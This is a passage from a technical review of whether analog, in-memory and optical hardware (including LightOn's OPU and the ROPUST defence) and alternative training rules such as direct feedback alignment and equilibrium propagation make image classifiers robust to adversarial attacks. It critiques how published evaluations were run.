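- The system runs each image many times and returns the majority class.

Noise in real devices mostly enters elsewhere. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip made of phase-change memory, a resistive memory, in which noise affects the weights and outputs of each crossbar. Weight noise turns the product Wx into (W + N)x = Wx + Nx. If the entries of N are independent with standard deviation s, the error in each output has standard deviation s‖x‖. An attacker who changes the image therefore also changes the noise, and the proof does not allow for this.

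Output noise comes closer to meeting the conditions for a guarantee. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) proved in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* that noise added after a later layer can also give a guarantee, but the guarantee is weaker the more the earlier layers can amplify a change to the image. The same reasoning applies to the radius of Cohen and colleagues. If the layers before the noise can amplify a change by at most a factor L, a radius R at the noisy layer guarantees a radius R/L at the input. With L = 5, the radius of 0.32 in the example shrinks to 0.064. L tends to grow with every layer, so noise in the first layer is the most useful.

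The distribution of this noise is known only approximately. Lammie and colleagues model the output noise as Gaussian with a fixed magnitude, and treat small circuit errors, such as voltage losses in the wires, as random too. That may be accurate enough to predict how well a chip classifies, but a proof would need bounds on the noise model's error. In the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, the guarantee for Gaussian noise depends on its variance in the direction where it is weakest, so an attacker could exploit a direction in which the device adds little noise.

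Device noise also changes over time. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, notes that the imperfections of analog hardware differ between devices and shift with temperature. An estimate of pA may therefore be wrong later.

Write errors stay fixed on each chip, so part of the noise is not fresh on each run. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) show the corresponding problem in software in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a smoothed classifier reuses the same noise every time and the attacker knows it, the certificate no longer holds. Testing many randomly drawn chips does not replace a proof, because it can underestimate the worst-case error, as *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) reports for a simulated wave-based network. Read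 noise changes between runs, but some of it changes slowly, so consecutive runs are not fully independent and 100,000 of them carry less information than the confidence bound assumes.

Voting is the easiest condition to meet, but it requires many runs. Cohen and colleagues used 100 runs for an ordinary ImageNet prediction, and the classifier still gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. With 10,000 runs, this fell to 1%. Repeating every computation 100 times would use up much of the energy analog hardware is meant to save.

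A limited search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that derives an adversarial certificate from physical noise in photonic or in-memory hardware, though some may exist. The closest work, by Klein, uses fluctuations of chaotic light as a controllable source of randomness. Control over the noise would help with the second condition, but this light follows Bose–Einstein statistics rather than a Gaussian distribution, and Klein uses it to estimate how uncertain a network is about its predictions, not to certify robustness. When smoothing is applied to data from an optical instrument, as in *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026), the guarantee still relies on Gaussian noise added to the classifier's input.

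### Noise without a vote

An analog chip normally classifies an image once, so the results of Pinot and colleagues fit it better than randomized smoothing does. They study the noisy network itself and bound how much accuracy an attacker can take away on average. Let Δ be the furthest that an allowed change can move the values at the layer where Gaussian noise enters, and v the noise variance in the quietest direction. In its simplest form, the bound is

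loss of accuracy ≤ 1 − e^(−Δ²/2v) · E[e^(−H)]

where H is the entropy of the network's answers for an image, a measure of how much they vary from run to run. More noise brings the first factor closer to 1 but raises H. The bound is also loose. If the network gives one class 90% of the time and another 10% of the time for every image, it permits a loss of 28 percentage points even when the attacker changes nothing. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) later extended these guarantees to a broader class of random classifiers.

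The experiments in the 2019 paper look more favourable than the bound. On CIFAR-10, a network with strong noise added to the image kept 58.7% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD with a budget of about 8/255, compared with 45.6% for adversarial training. The noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.8% to 82.4%. But the PGD attack was probably weak, because an undefended network kept 38.4% accuracy against it, and a well-tuned attack usually reduces that to almost zero. Against a different white-box attack, the noisy network was only about two percentage points more accurate than the adversarially trained one. Pinot and colleagues averaged 80 runs per attack step and accept that averaging over many more runs would weaken their results.

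Knowing the noise distribution helps the attacker as well as the defender. *May the Noise be with you* (2023) attacked networks with noise in the first layer. It used a formula for the loss that includes the noise level, so the attacker didn't have to average over runs. The noisy networks were vulnerable.

### How much random defences add

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) retested five random defences that earlier researchers had broken with EOT. They ran plain gradient attacks without EOT's averaging, using other step sizes and, in some cases, more steps. The attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images, because the averaging again happened across steps. EOT did help against strong Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5), where it raised the success rate of a targeted attack from 34.8% to 40.3% for the same number of gradient computations.

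They also explain why a random defence can appear to work. In their simplest model, an input is a single number, scattered around +1 for one class and −1 for the other with variance 1, and the classifier looks only at the sign. The defence adds noise with mean 1. For noise of variance 1 and an attacker who can shift the input by 0.5, their formulas give these values:

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
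|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Classifier adjusted to the noise | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Adjusted, with a vote over many runs | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which improves when noise is added and falls again as the classifier is trained to handle the noise. The third column shows that this improvement is misleading, because the noisy classifier gets fewer inputs right under attack than the undefended one. A larger share of its correct answers survive the attack only because the noise has already cost it many of the answers that an attack would easily have changed.

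Voting brings back the undefended classifier in this model. This is consistent with randomized smoothing because the model is linear, and Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves a linear classifier unchanged and certifies the margin it already had. Smoothing does change neural networks, which are nonlinear, and in the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 experiments it made them considerably more robust than undefended networks of the same design.

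The trade-off matters for analog hardware because engineers often train networks with simulated device noise to recover lost accuracy. In experiments on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Gao and colleagues found that training on a defence's random transformations restored accuracy to over 90% but also let attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time. Their theorem covers noise at the input, so it may not fully apply to noise in the weights.

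Randomness can even help an attacker who keeps submitting the same image. Lucas and colleagues point out that if a noisy classifier labels an image correctly with probability p on each run, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. At p = 0.9, the chance of ten correct labels in a row is 35%, and one error may be enough to let a forbidden file past a filter. Voting reduces this risk, but with 100 noisy copies per vote, randomized smoothing still lost more accuracy to repeated attempts than a version that used the same noise every time.

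Lucas and colleagues then tested whether the protection depended on randomness by fixing the random seed in three defences and attacking them with PGD. Smoothing was equally robust with fixed noise once each vote used about five copies. A defence that cleans up images with an energy-based model gave nearly identical results with fixed and fresh noise. For DiffPure, which removes noise with a diffusion model, robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed pattern, but alternating between three patterns restored it to 88%. Most of the protection therefore came from voting or cleaning, which a digital computer can do equally well. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence that has no principled reason for including it.

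Noise that changes with every query hinders researchers testing a defence as well as attackers who rely on queries, so Lucas and colleagues recommend testing every random defence with its noise fixed as well. An analog chip has no random seed to fix, so researchers can run that test only in simulation.

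## Training without exact gradients and its effect on robustness

Training rules that don't need exact gradients also run on ordinary processors, so researchers can test in software whether the rule itself makes a network harder to attack. Several have tested direct feedback alignment (DFA), which trains the layers below the OPU, and related rules.

### How direct feedback alignment works

Layer i of a network multiplies the values from the layer below, hᵢ₋₁, by its weights Wᵢ to get aᵢ, and then applies a nonlinear function f to get hᵢ. To train the layer, backpropagation computes an error signal δᵢ, the derivative of the loss with respect to aᵢ, from the error signal of the layer above:

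ΔWᵢ = −η · δᵢhᵢ₋₁ᵀ, with δᵢ = (Wᵢ₊₁ᵀδᵢ₊₁) ⊙ f′(aᵢ)

Here η is the step size, ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The term Wᵢ₊₁ᵀδᵢ₊₁ sends the error back through the same weights that carried the values forward. If those weights are inside an OPU, the trainer cannot compute it. DFA keeps the rest of the update and replaces this term:

ΔWᵢ = −η · δᵢhᵢ₋₁ᵀ, with δᵢ = (Bᵢe) ⊙ f′(aᵢ)

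The vector e is the error at the network's output, usually the prediction minus the correct answer for common loss functions. Bᵢ is a random matrix that stays fixed throughout training. Each layer receives the output error directly, so no signal travels backwards through the layers in between. An older rule, feedback alignment (FA), passes the error back layer by layer but uses a fixed random matrix in place of each Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ.

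A random signal can train a network because the weights adapt to it. Take a network with two layers and no nonlinearity, and suppose that W₁ starts at zero. For an input x with output error e, the rule changes W₁ by −η(Be)xᵀ, so the hidden values for x become −η‖x‖²Be. The output layer learns in the ordinary way, by −η times the error times the hidden values. If the error has barely changed, this adds η²‖x‖² · eeᵀBᵀ to W₂. The signal that backpropagation would send down, W₂ᵀe, therefore gains

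η²‖x‖²‖e‖² · Be

which points in exactly the direction DFA uses. As training goes on, the random signal becomes a better approximation of the true one.

In deep networks, the updates from feedback alignment (FA) remain only a rough match for those of backpropagation. Akrout (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, cites measurements on two standard image classifiers in which the two updates stayed more than 80 degrees apart in most layers. An update at any angle below 90 degrees still lowers the loss if the steps are small, but at 80 degrees its component in the direction of the backpropagation update is only about 17% of its length.

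Networks trained with DFA are less accurate than those trained with backpropagation, especially convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, which probably leaves it too little freedom to adapt to a random matrix. *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms* (Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, 2021) reports error rates on MNIST of 1.6% for DFA and 0.9% for backpropagation. The rates were 32% and 10% on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network, and 82% and 30% on ImageNet. *ROPUST* (Cappelli, Launay and colleagues, 2021), a later defence built on the OPU, avoids the problem by taking already trained convolutional layers from another network and using DFA only for a fully connected layer.

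### A weak attack signal is not a robust network

The case for DFA as a defence often merges two claims: that attacks computed with the training signal are weak, and that the trained network has fewer adversarial examples. The first could be true even if the network is as fragile as any other.

An attacker who has the weights of a network trained without exact gradients can still compute the exact gradient if every layer is differentiable. The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels as W₁ᵀδ₁, where each δ comes from backpropagation's formula. That formula depends only on the current weights and layer values, not on how the network was trained. The attacker can copy the weights into an ordinary network and run PGD.

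Akrout tested the claim about the attack signal by training LeNet, a small convolutional network, with backpropagation and with feedback alignment (FA). He attacked each version using gradients from its own training rule, with FGSM and two ten-step variants of it, at maximum perturbations from 0 to 1. On MNIST, the FA network kept 98% accuracy, while the backpropagation network's accuracy fell to 0.03%. Akrout described this as actual robustness.

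The FA network can't be this robust if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as usual. A budget of 0.5 would let the attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then exceed 10% accuracy by much. The FA network's accuracy stayed around 97% up to a budget of 1, so the attacks missed adversarial examples that must exist. A transfer test in the same paper found some of them by using adversarial examples made on the backpropagation network, which fooled the FA network on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the FA network's advantage against attacks using its own gradients was already smaller.

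The attack is probably weak partly because of its last step, from the first layer to the pixels. In the two-layer example, W₂ adapts to B because the layer below it has learned from B. No trained layer lies below the pixels, so training doesn't use the random matrix that carries the error down to them, and nothing makes the first layer's weights match it. An attacker who knows those weights would use them instead of the random matrix.

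Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout ran a broader test on CIFAR-10, with four gradient attacks and two query attacks. Networks trained with FA and DFA lost little accuracy to the gradient attacks at budgets up to 0.1, about three times the common 8/255. None of the alternative rules improved robustness to Square Attack, which uses no gradients. We would expect this if the rules had only made the attacker's gradients less useful. However, FA and rules that feed back only the signs of the real weights resisted the other query attack, which changes up to five pixels, better than backpropagation did, which is evidence against that explanation. But they ran the query attacks on only 500 images, and most defences aim at a different kind of budget from a limit on the number of changed pixels.

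*Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners* (Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi, 2025) reports the same pattern in networks trained with backpropagation and then fine-tuned with a sign-based rule, which uses a feedback matrix with the same signs as the real weights but different magnitudes. Under FGSM and five-step PGD, these networks were up to 72 percentage points more accurate than networks fine-tuned with backpropagation. Under two attacks that use only the output label, no rule had an advantage. One of these attacks, HopSkipJump, reduced an 18-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 15.6% after fine-tuning with backpropagation and to between 12.5% and 18.7% after sign-based fine-tuning. These figures are rough, since nearly all the accuracies in the paper are multiples of 1/32, as if each came from a single batch of 32 images.

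Berriche and colleagues attribute the gain in robustness to approximate gradients that obscure the exact ones. They suggest developing attacks tailored to these training rules, but attacking the trained network with its exact gradient would already be a fair test.

A poor training signal also reduces accuracy. In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019) trained the feedback weights too, and their networks were almost as accurate on ImageNet as those trained with backpropagation. Better feedback weights are closer to the forward weights, so the signal they carry should also be more useful to an attacker.

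### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation is a training rule that suits analog circuits, because it uses a physical system's tendency to settle. Connections between layers run in both directions, and after an input x arrives, the values s of all the units keep changing until they reach a steady state, much as voltages in a circuit do. A function Φ(x, s, θ), similar to an energy, governs the process, and the steady state s* satisfies

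s* = ∂Φ/∂s, evaluated at s*

To train the network, the trainer first lets it settle freely. The trainer then nudges the outputs slightly towards the correct answer, with strength β, and records the new steady state s⁺. A nudge of the same size in the opposite direction gives s⁻. The weights change in proportion to

(1/2β) · [∂Φ/∂θ(s⁺) − ∂Φ/∂θ(s⁻)]

For a single connection, ∂Φ/∂θ is the product of the values at its two ends. The hardware can therefore update each weight using local values, without a separate circuit for the backward pass.

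As β shrinks towards zero, this update approaches the exact gradient. Equilibrium propagation is therefore not a noisy substitute for it, as DFA is, so a robustness gain would need another explanation. Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) propose in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* that settling removes small changes to the input, because the altered image often leads to the same steady state.

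They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, and attacked them with PGD, Square Attack, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, a white-box method that searches for small changes that fool the network. For the gradient attacks, they differentiated through the settling, treating each step as a layer, to calculate how the output after a given number of steps depends on the pixels. These attacks became stronger as they included more steps, and levelled off at about 60 to 70. They should have become weaker if settling had merely made the gradient vanish.

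The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100. The budgets for PGD and adversarial training are Euclidean lengths, and the others are per pixel value.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 0.49 | Square, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 3/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 67% | 13% | 12% | 15% | 7% |
| Equilibrium propagation | 64% | 24% | 24% | 27% | 6% |
| Adversarial training, budget 0.5 | 62% | 43% | 32% | 51% | 17% |
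| Adversarial training, budget 1.0 | 56% | 47% | 38% | 51% | 26% |

Equilibrium propagation produces more robust networks than backpropagation at small perturbation budgets, but under AutoAttack the advantage is gone by 8/255. AutoAttack also does far more damage than the gradient-free Square Attack alone, so its gradient-based attacks evidently had useful gradients. Adversarial training does much better, even though changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74, well beyond the budgets used in training.

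Mansingh and colleagues describe their networks as comparable to adversarially trained ones. This description is most accurate for Square Attack on CIFAR-10, where equilibrium propagation kept 47% accuracy at 8/255, against 50% and 55% for adversarial training and 13% for backpropagation. Equilibrium propagation did better than adversarial training under the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-100, but that attack has no fixed budget, so the result is hard to compare with the others. Mansingh and colleagues also averaged accuracy over all attacks and strengths, which gives the weakest attacks as much influence as the strongest.

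Some of the CIFAR-10 figures need checking. The four accuracies for equilibrium propagation under AutoAttack are identical to the four under PGD, even though the attacks used different budgets and distance measures, so one set may be a copying error. One adversarially trained network scores 79% under the weakest PGD attack but 74% on unaltered images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under attack should never exceed accuracy on the same images without an attack.

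The comparison also changes both the training rule and the architecture, since the network trained with equilibrium propagation has feedback connections and the one trained with backpropagation doesn't. Training the network with feedback connections by backpropagation through its settling steps would show how much the rule contributes to robustness. Settling alone is probably not enough, because Mansingh and colleagues report that deep equilibrium models, which also settle before producing an output, are not robust without adversarial training or other help.

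### Other local rules

Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, trained simulated transistor circuits with a close relative of equilibrium propagation. A circuit with 1,247 transistors classified 98.1% of small images of handwritten digits correctly, and circuits retrained with mismatched transistors and measurement noise reached 96.9%. They call this robustness, meaning robustness to random errors, not to an attacker. They also calculated how strongly each pixel affects each class score, to help explain the circuit's decisions. An attacker with the same circuit model could use those sensitivities as a gradient.

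Networks trained without gradients can still be vulnerable to gradient attacks. In Fuzzy ARTMAP, categories compete for each input, and the winning category determines the label. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) adapted PGD to this competition and found it stronger than transfer attacks on all four datasets tested. The abrupt choice of a winner gave no inherent protection. Robustness improved when an input had to match a category more closely to be accepted, a requirement that changes the function the network computes.

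*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) claims that robustness emerges from another alternative training rule, oscillatory predictive learning, and uses AutoAttack to evaluate it. AutoAttack is informative about a network trained with such a rule only if its three gradient-based attacks receive the network's exact gradient. Attack software normally uses whatever gradient the network's code returns, and code written for an alternative rule may return the training signal instead of the exact gradient.

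### What software can and cannot isolate

Researchers can best isolate the effect of a training rule in software, by training the same network with DFA and with backpropagation, bringing both versions to similar accuracy on unaltered images, and attacking each with both exact gradients and queries. The feedback-alignment studies by Akrout, by Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, and by Berriche and colleagues compared rules mainly through attacks that used the substitute gradients. The optical studies come closer to isolating the effect because their simulated ablations remove DFA and the hidden weights separately.

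Software experiments cannot show how well a physical device hides its weights. A simulation holds all the weights in memory, so they are hidden from the attacker only if the researchers choose to withhold them.

A hidden layer also makes the weakness of substitute gradients relevant again, because the attacker can no longer calculate the exact one. Cappelli, Launay and colleagues attacked *ROPUST* with BPDA rather than DFA, because earlier work had found DFA attacks ineffective. But the two-layer example suggests a stronger way to use DFA. Training pulls the true error signal below the device towards Be, and B, unlike U, may be stored on the host computer. An attacker who copies B could use Be in place of the signal that should have come through the device, then calculate exact gradients from there down to the pixels. Akrout's results don't rule this out, because his attack did not switch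 to the real weights below any layer. Researchers could test the idea with just a simulated OPU, since they would know U and could measure the angle between Be and the true signal directly.

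## Experiments with an optical processor

Researchers at LightOn, which makes the OPU, ran the two main tests of optical hardware as a defence, both in 2021. Cappelli and colleagues first built an OPU into an image classifier that had no other defence (January), then into networks that other groups had already made robust, mostly by adversarial training (*ROPUST*, July). Both studies report large gains in accuracy under attack. How much these gains mean depends largely on what the attacker used in place of the hidden matrix U.

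### A classifier with one optical layer

The first study used VGG-16, a standard image classifier with a stack of convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Cappelli and colleagues replaced the second fully connected layer with an OPU and called the result VGG-OPU. An image goes through it in five steps:

1. The convolutional layers reduce the image to 512 numbers, its features.
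2. A fully connected layer with weights W₁ turns the features into 512 new values.
3. A threshold turns each value into a bit, according to its sign.
4. The OPU multiplies the vector of bits, z, by U and returns 8,000 light intensities, |Uz|².
5. The last layer, with weights W₃, turns the intensities into a score for each class.

The optical device performs only the fourth step. The host computer does the rest and stores all the other weights as ordinary files. These sizes apply to the white-box tests. The transfer tests used 1,024 bits, and the query tests used 2,000 bits and 10,000 intensities.

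Backpropagation trains W₃. For the layer below the OPU, DFA computes the error signal by multiplying the output error e by a fixed random matrix B. Ordinary backpropagation then carries this signal down through the convolutional layers. The layer below the OPU has to be fully connected, because DFA trains convolutional layers badly. On unaltered images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, VGG-OPU was about as accurate as an ordinary VGG-16.

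### White-box attacks with substitute gradients

In the white-box tests, Cappelli and colleagues gave the attacker access to everything except U. They ran 50 steps of PGD against a network with a real OPU. Because the gradient cannot pass through the device, they tried two substitutes for it.

One attack was a form of BPDA. In the backward pass, it replaced the threshold with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and U with another, unrelated random matrix R.

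The other was a DFA attack, which sends a random projection of the output error to the layer below the OPU and calculates exact gradients from there down to the pixels. The study describes this as the method it used for training, which suggests that the attacker had the same random matrix B and could benefit from the alignment between Be and the true error signal.

VGG-OPU was 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate under these attacks than the ordinary VGG-16 was under PGD with exact gradients. At the largest budgets, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero, while VGG-OPU still did better than random guessing. BPDA reduced accuracy no more than the DFA attack did. FGSM, the one-step attack, gave the same pattern.

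However, the attacker had the exact gradient for one network and a substitute for the other, so the gap of 20 to 40 points reflects the difference between the attacks as well as any difference between the networks.

Comparing the budgets with other results also requires converting them first. For the white-box tests, the researchers scaled pixel values from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so a budget of 0.1 allows the same change as 0.05 on the usual scale, or about 13/255. For the query attacks, they used the usual scale of 0 to 1. The same budget number therefore allows half as much change in the white-box tests as in the query tests.

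### Why the failed attacks are weak evidence

BPDA works when the substitute resembles the real layer, but R shares only its statistics with U. In 512 dimensions, two independent random directions are almost at right angles: the cosine of the angle between them typically has a magnitude of about 1/√512, or 0.04, and is as likely to be negative as positive. At the OPU's input, an attacker who uses R is therefore as likely to move slightly the wrong way as slightly the right way. Extra steps don't average this error out, because R stays the same.

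The attack can still do some damage, because the layers below the OPU use their real weights in the backward pass, so the attacker pushes the features consistently in some direction. But we would expect this attack to do badly against both fragile and robust networks, so we can't tell from its failure which of the two VGG-OPU is. The failure does confirm that an arbitrary matrix can't replace U, but Cappelli and colleagues take it as confirmation that hidden parameters protect the network.

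The DFA attack is a better test, but it has a weakness too. The entries of e add up to zero, so with ten classes Be can vary in only nine independent directions. Be is identical for any two images with the same output error, whereas the true signal also depends on the pattern of light that each image produces, because the detector squares the wave. Be can therefore match only the part of the signal that many images share. This may be enough for training, which adds up small updates from thousands of images, but an attacker wants the right direction for one image. The study does not report the angle between Be and the true signal, so we don't know how closely they matched.

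Cappelli and colleagues argue that hiding U forces attackers to rely on imprecise approximations. If it does, a supporter of the OPU could reply that a test using such approximations is realistic.

This reply is reasonable for an attacker who has copied the host computer's files but has no access to the OPU. But that attacker could not have carried out either attack in the study, because both need the output error e at every step, and calculating e requires running the current image through the OPU. The attacker in these tests could use the OPU 50 times per image but did not try to learn from it how the bits affect the output.

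Such an attacker could get a much better gradient without recovering U. The OPU's input has only 512 bits, so the attacker can flip one bit at a time, send each altered vector to the device and calculate how the loss changes. Each gradient takes 513 runs, including one with no bit flipped. The measured changes can serve as the gradient at the OPU's input, and the rest of the backward pass works as before. This gradient is approximate, because flipping several bits together can have a different effect from the sum of the single flips, but it comes from measurements of the real layer. Fifty steps of PGD would take 25,650 runs per image.

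An attacker without the device could also target the bits sent to the OPU. The OPU receives only these bits, so two images that produce the same bits must receive the same label, whatever U is. The attacker can pick an image of another class, record its bits, and use PGD to change the original image until its bits match. This is possible because every layer involved is digital and the attacker has all the weights. The budget may be too small for a perfect match, but a partial match could be enough to change the label. The two studies report neither kind of attack, so we don't know how well either would work.

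Cappelli and colleagues also suggest replacing U regularly, so that an attacker never has time to recover it. Changing the wavelength of the light produces a new matrix with the same scattering medium, and the owner then only has to fine-tune the classifier. Regular replacement makes U more like an encryption key. It would not stop the bit-flipping attack, which measures whatever matrix is in use at the time.

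### Query attacks on a simulated processor

Query attacks don't need U or a gradient, so they are a better test of the network's own robustness. Cappelli and colleagues ran three of these attacks (NES, bandits and the parsimonious attack) with a budget of 8/256 and up to 15,000 queries per image, only on images the network had classified correctly. They simulated the OPU for convenience.

The parsimonious attack was the strongest. It fooled the ordinary VGG-16 on every image in both datasets, but fooled VGG-OPU on only 70% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of CIFAR-100 images. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the CIFAR-100 improvement as 20 or 22 points instead of 24.) On CIFAR-10, the OPU lowered the success rate of NES by 5 points and that of bandits by 10. On CIFAR-100, it lowered both by only about 1 point.

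So VGG-OPU does have adversarial examples for most images within a common perturbation budget, and an attacker with no inside knowledge can find them. The CIFAR-10 networks in the study's transfer tests classified up to about 85% of unaltered images correctly. If VGG-OPU's accuracy is also about 85%, its robust accuracy is about 26%, because the attack failed on 30% of the images that the network had classified correctly. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 46% at nearly the same budget, even against an attacker who knew all its weights. The comparison is rough because the two networks have different designs, but adversarial training did much better.

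VGG-OPU's true accuracy under attack may be even lower. Cappelli and colleagues started the parsimonious attack with blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and report using no hierarchical evaluation, which appears to mean that the attack skipped its usual move to smaller blocks. It would then have chosen whether to raise or lower the values in only 192 blocks, 64 in each of the three colour channels, instead of 3,072 individual values. This coarse search was enough to defeat the ordinary network, but a finer one might have made VGG-OPU misclassify some of the images it still got right.

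To find the source of the improvement, the researchers used the hybrid method to train several versions of the network to similar accuracy on CIFAR-10. The training method alone gave no protection against the query attacks that estimate gradients. The table shows the effect of adding the threshold, the random projection |Uz|², or both. The transfer column is for a separate test, discussed below.

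| Added to the network | Success of bandits | Success of parsimonious attack | Resistance to transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | about 5 points lower | 20 points lower | no worse |
| Random projection only | about 5 points lower | almost unchanged | lower |
| Both, as in the OPU | 20 points lower | 40 points lower | between the other two |

The drops in the bottom row are larger than those in the main experiment. The ablation used a smaller OPU, with 1,024 input bits instead of 2,000, and started from a network trained with the hybrid method instead of ordinary backpropagation. Either difference could explain the larger drops.

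All the query results come from a simulation, so the protection they show does not need optics or secrecy. Adding a threshold and a known random matrix to a digital network would have the same effect.

It is also unclear whether the threshold and projection remove adversarial examples or only make them harder to find. Cappelli and colleagues favour the second explanation, at least in part, and suggest that the binary layer makes the loss harder for an attacker to navigate. The parsimonious attack changes a block and checks whether the loss has moved in the right direction. With a threshold in the network, some changes to the image flip no bits and have no effect, while others flip several bits at once and make the loss jump. A greedy search can then easily get stuck, even if an adversarial example exists elsewhere within the budget.

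In a simulation, the researchers know U, so they could check this directly. They could run PGD on the images that survived the parsimonious attack, using BPDA for the threshold and the real U in the backward pass. If PGD succeeds on an image, the parsimonious attack missed an adversarial example that existed. The first study does not include this test, but *ROPUST* includes a similar ablation.

### Transfer attacks and the training rule

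For the transfer tests, Cappelli and colleagues made adversarial examples with PGD on a separate VGG-16 and tested them on the ordinary VGG-16 and on VGG-OPU, this time with a real OPU. To build VGG-OPU, they trained a VGG-16 without an optical layer by the hybrid method, then added the OPU and fine-tuned only the classifier. VGG-OPU was 15 to 45 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where transfer attacks did less damage to begin with, the gain was 3 to 10 points.

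The ablation shows that the gain comes from the training method. A VGG-16 with hybrid training and no optical layer resisted transfer attacks better than the same network with an OPU. The random projection reduced resistance, and the threshold restored some of it. Fine-tuning an OPU classifier on features already trained with the hybrid method preserved their resistance, so the researchers trained the target in two stages. This fits their suggestion that DFA produces different features from backpropagation.

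If so, the attacker's choice of surrogate model matters a great deal. The surrogate had the same design as the ordinary target and, by the researchers' account, the same kind of features, so it matched that target well and the other badly. Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks transfer better when surrogate and target are both defended or both undefended. An attacker who knows about the defence could also train the surrogate by the hybrid method, since Cappelli and colleagues have published their code and the method runs on a standard processor. The study reports no such test. Until someone tries it, the gain shows that attacks made for ordinary networks work less well on DFA features, but not that DFA features are robust.

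Cappelli and colleagues also trained a second version of VGG-OPU with lower accuracy on unaltered images, about 80% instead of 85% on CIFAR-10 and 68% instead of 72% on CIFAR-100. It resisted transfer attacks better, and they present this trade-off as a choice for a network's owner. But they measured accuracy under attack only on images that both the surrogate and the target classified correctly without an attack, so the extra images that the less accurate version gets wrong from the start don't count against it. The same way of counting made the random defence in Gao and colleagues' simple model look better than it was. Measuring accuracy under attack on all test images would show how much the second version gains once those errors are included.

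### Adding the processor to robust networks

The *ROPUST* paper accepts that hidden parameters by themselves fall short of adversarial training, and it combines the two. Cappelli and colleagues took nine models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard and collection of robust networks. They kept each model's convolutional layers fixed and replaced its classifier with a new one containing a fully connected layer, a threshold, an OPU with 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs, and a final layer. The complete module computes

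softmax(W₃ · |U · sign(W₁x)|²)

where x now stands for the features from the convolutional layers and softmax turns scores into probabilities. They trained the module on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs, or passes through the data, which could take as little as ten minutes on one graphics card. Since the convolutional layers stayed fixed, DFA trained only W₁.

This design avoids the difficulty of running adversarial training through a hidden layer, because the adversarial training is finished before the OPU is added. But the new classifier was not trained on adversarial examples, so it may use the robust features less effectively than the classifier it replaced, a weakness that ordinary accuracy tests don't detect.

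The researchers tested the new networks with the four attacks in AutoAttack, which run one after another, each on the images that the network still classified correctly. All nine networks kept more accuracy than the original models. They also kept more when the researchers made the adversarial examples on the original model and used them against the new networks. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same or rose slightly, with one exception. Based on these results, Cappelli and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art robustness and proposed that RobustBench accept defences that hide their parameters.

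However, the comparison with the leaderboard is uneven. Three of the four attacks use gradients, which were exact for the original models. For the new networks, the researchers approximated the gradients using BPDA with a random matrix in place of U, a substitute that had done no better than the DFA attack in the first study.

Cappelli and colleagues ran an ablation on one of the nine models, an 18-layer network, using a simulated OPU and removing one part of the defence at a time. Under a white-box attack, removing the threshold or the squaring had no effect on accuracy, but revealing the matrix to the attacker caused a large drop.

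This last result is the strongest evidence in either study about the kind of protection an OPU gives. Giving the attacker the real U does not change how the network classifies any image, so if accuracy under attack falls sharply, the attack with the random matrix must have missed adversarial examples for many of the images that the network seemed to classify robustly. Uesato and colleagues would call this part of the measured gain obscurity. It may still be useful against an attacker who can't obtain the matrix or measure its effects, and *ROPUST* also tests an attacker who first estimates U.

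Accuracy under attack also fell sharply when the researchers trained the module with backpropagation instead of DFA. They conclude that DFA produces partly robust features, but the evidence for this is less clear. Switching to backpropagation also meant removing the threshold, although removing the threshold alone made no difference. The researchers presumably still withheld U, since they were removing one part at a time. If so, both versions faced an attack with a nearly useless gradient, and the result can't show which one has fewer adversarial examples. A fair comparison would use the exact gradient for both versions, which is possible in a simulation.

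Resistance to transfer attacks hardly changed when the researchers removed any single part. This resistance may come simply from replacing the classifier, since the attacker makes the adversarial examples for the original.

### The unexplained result for Square Attack

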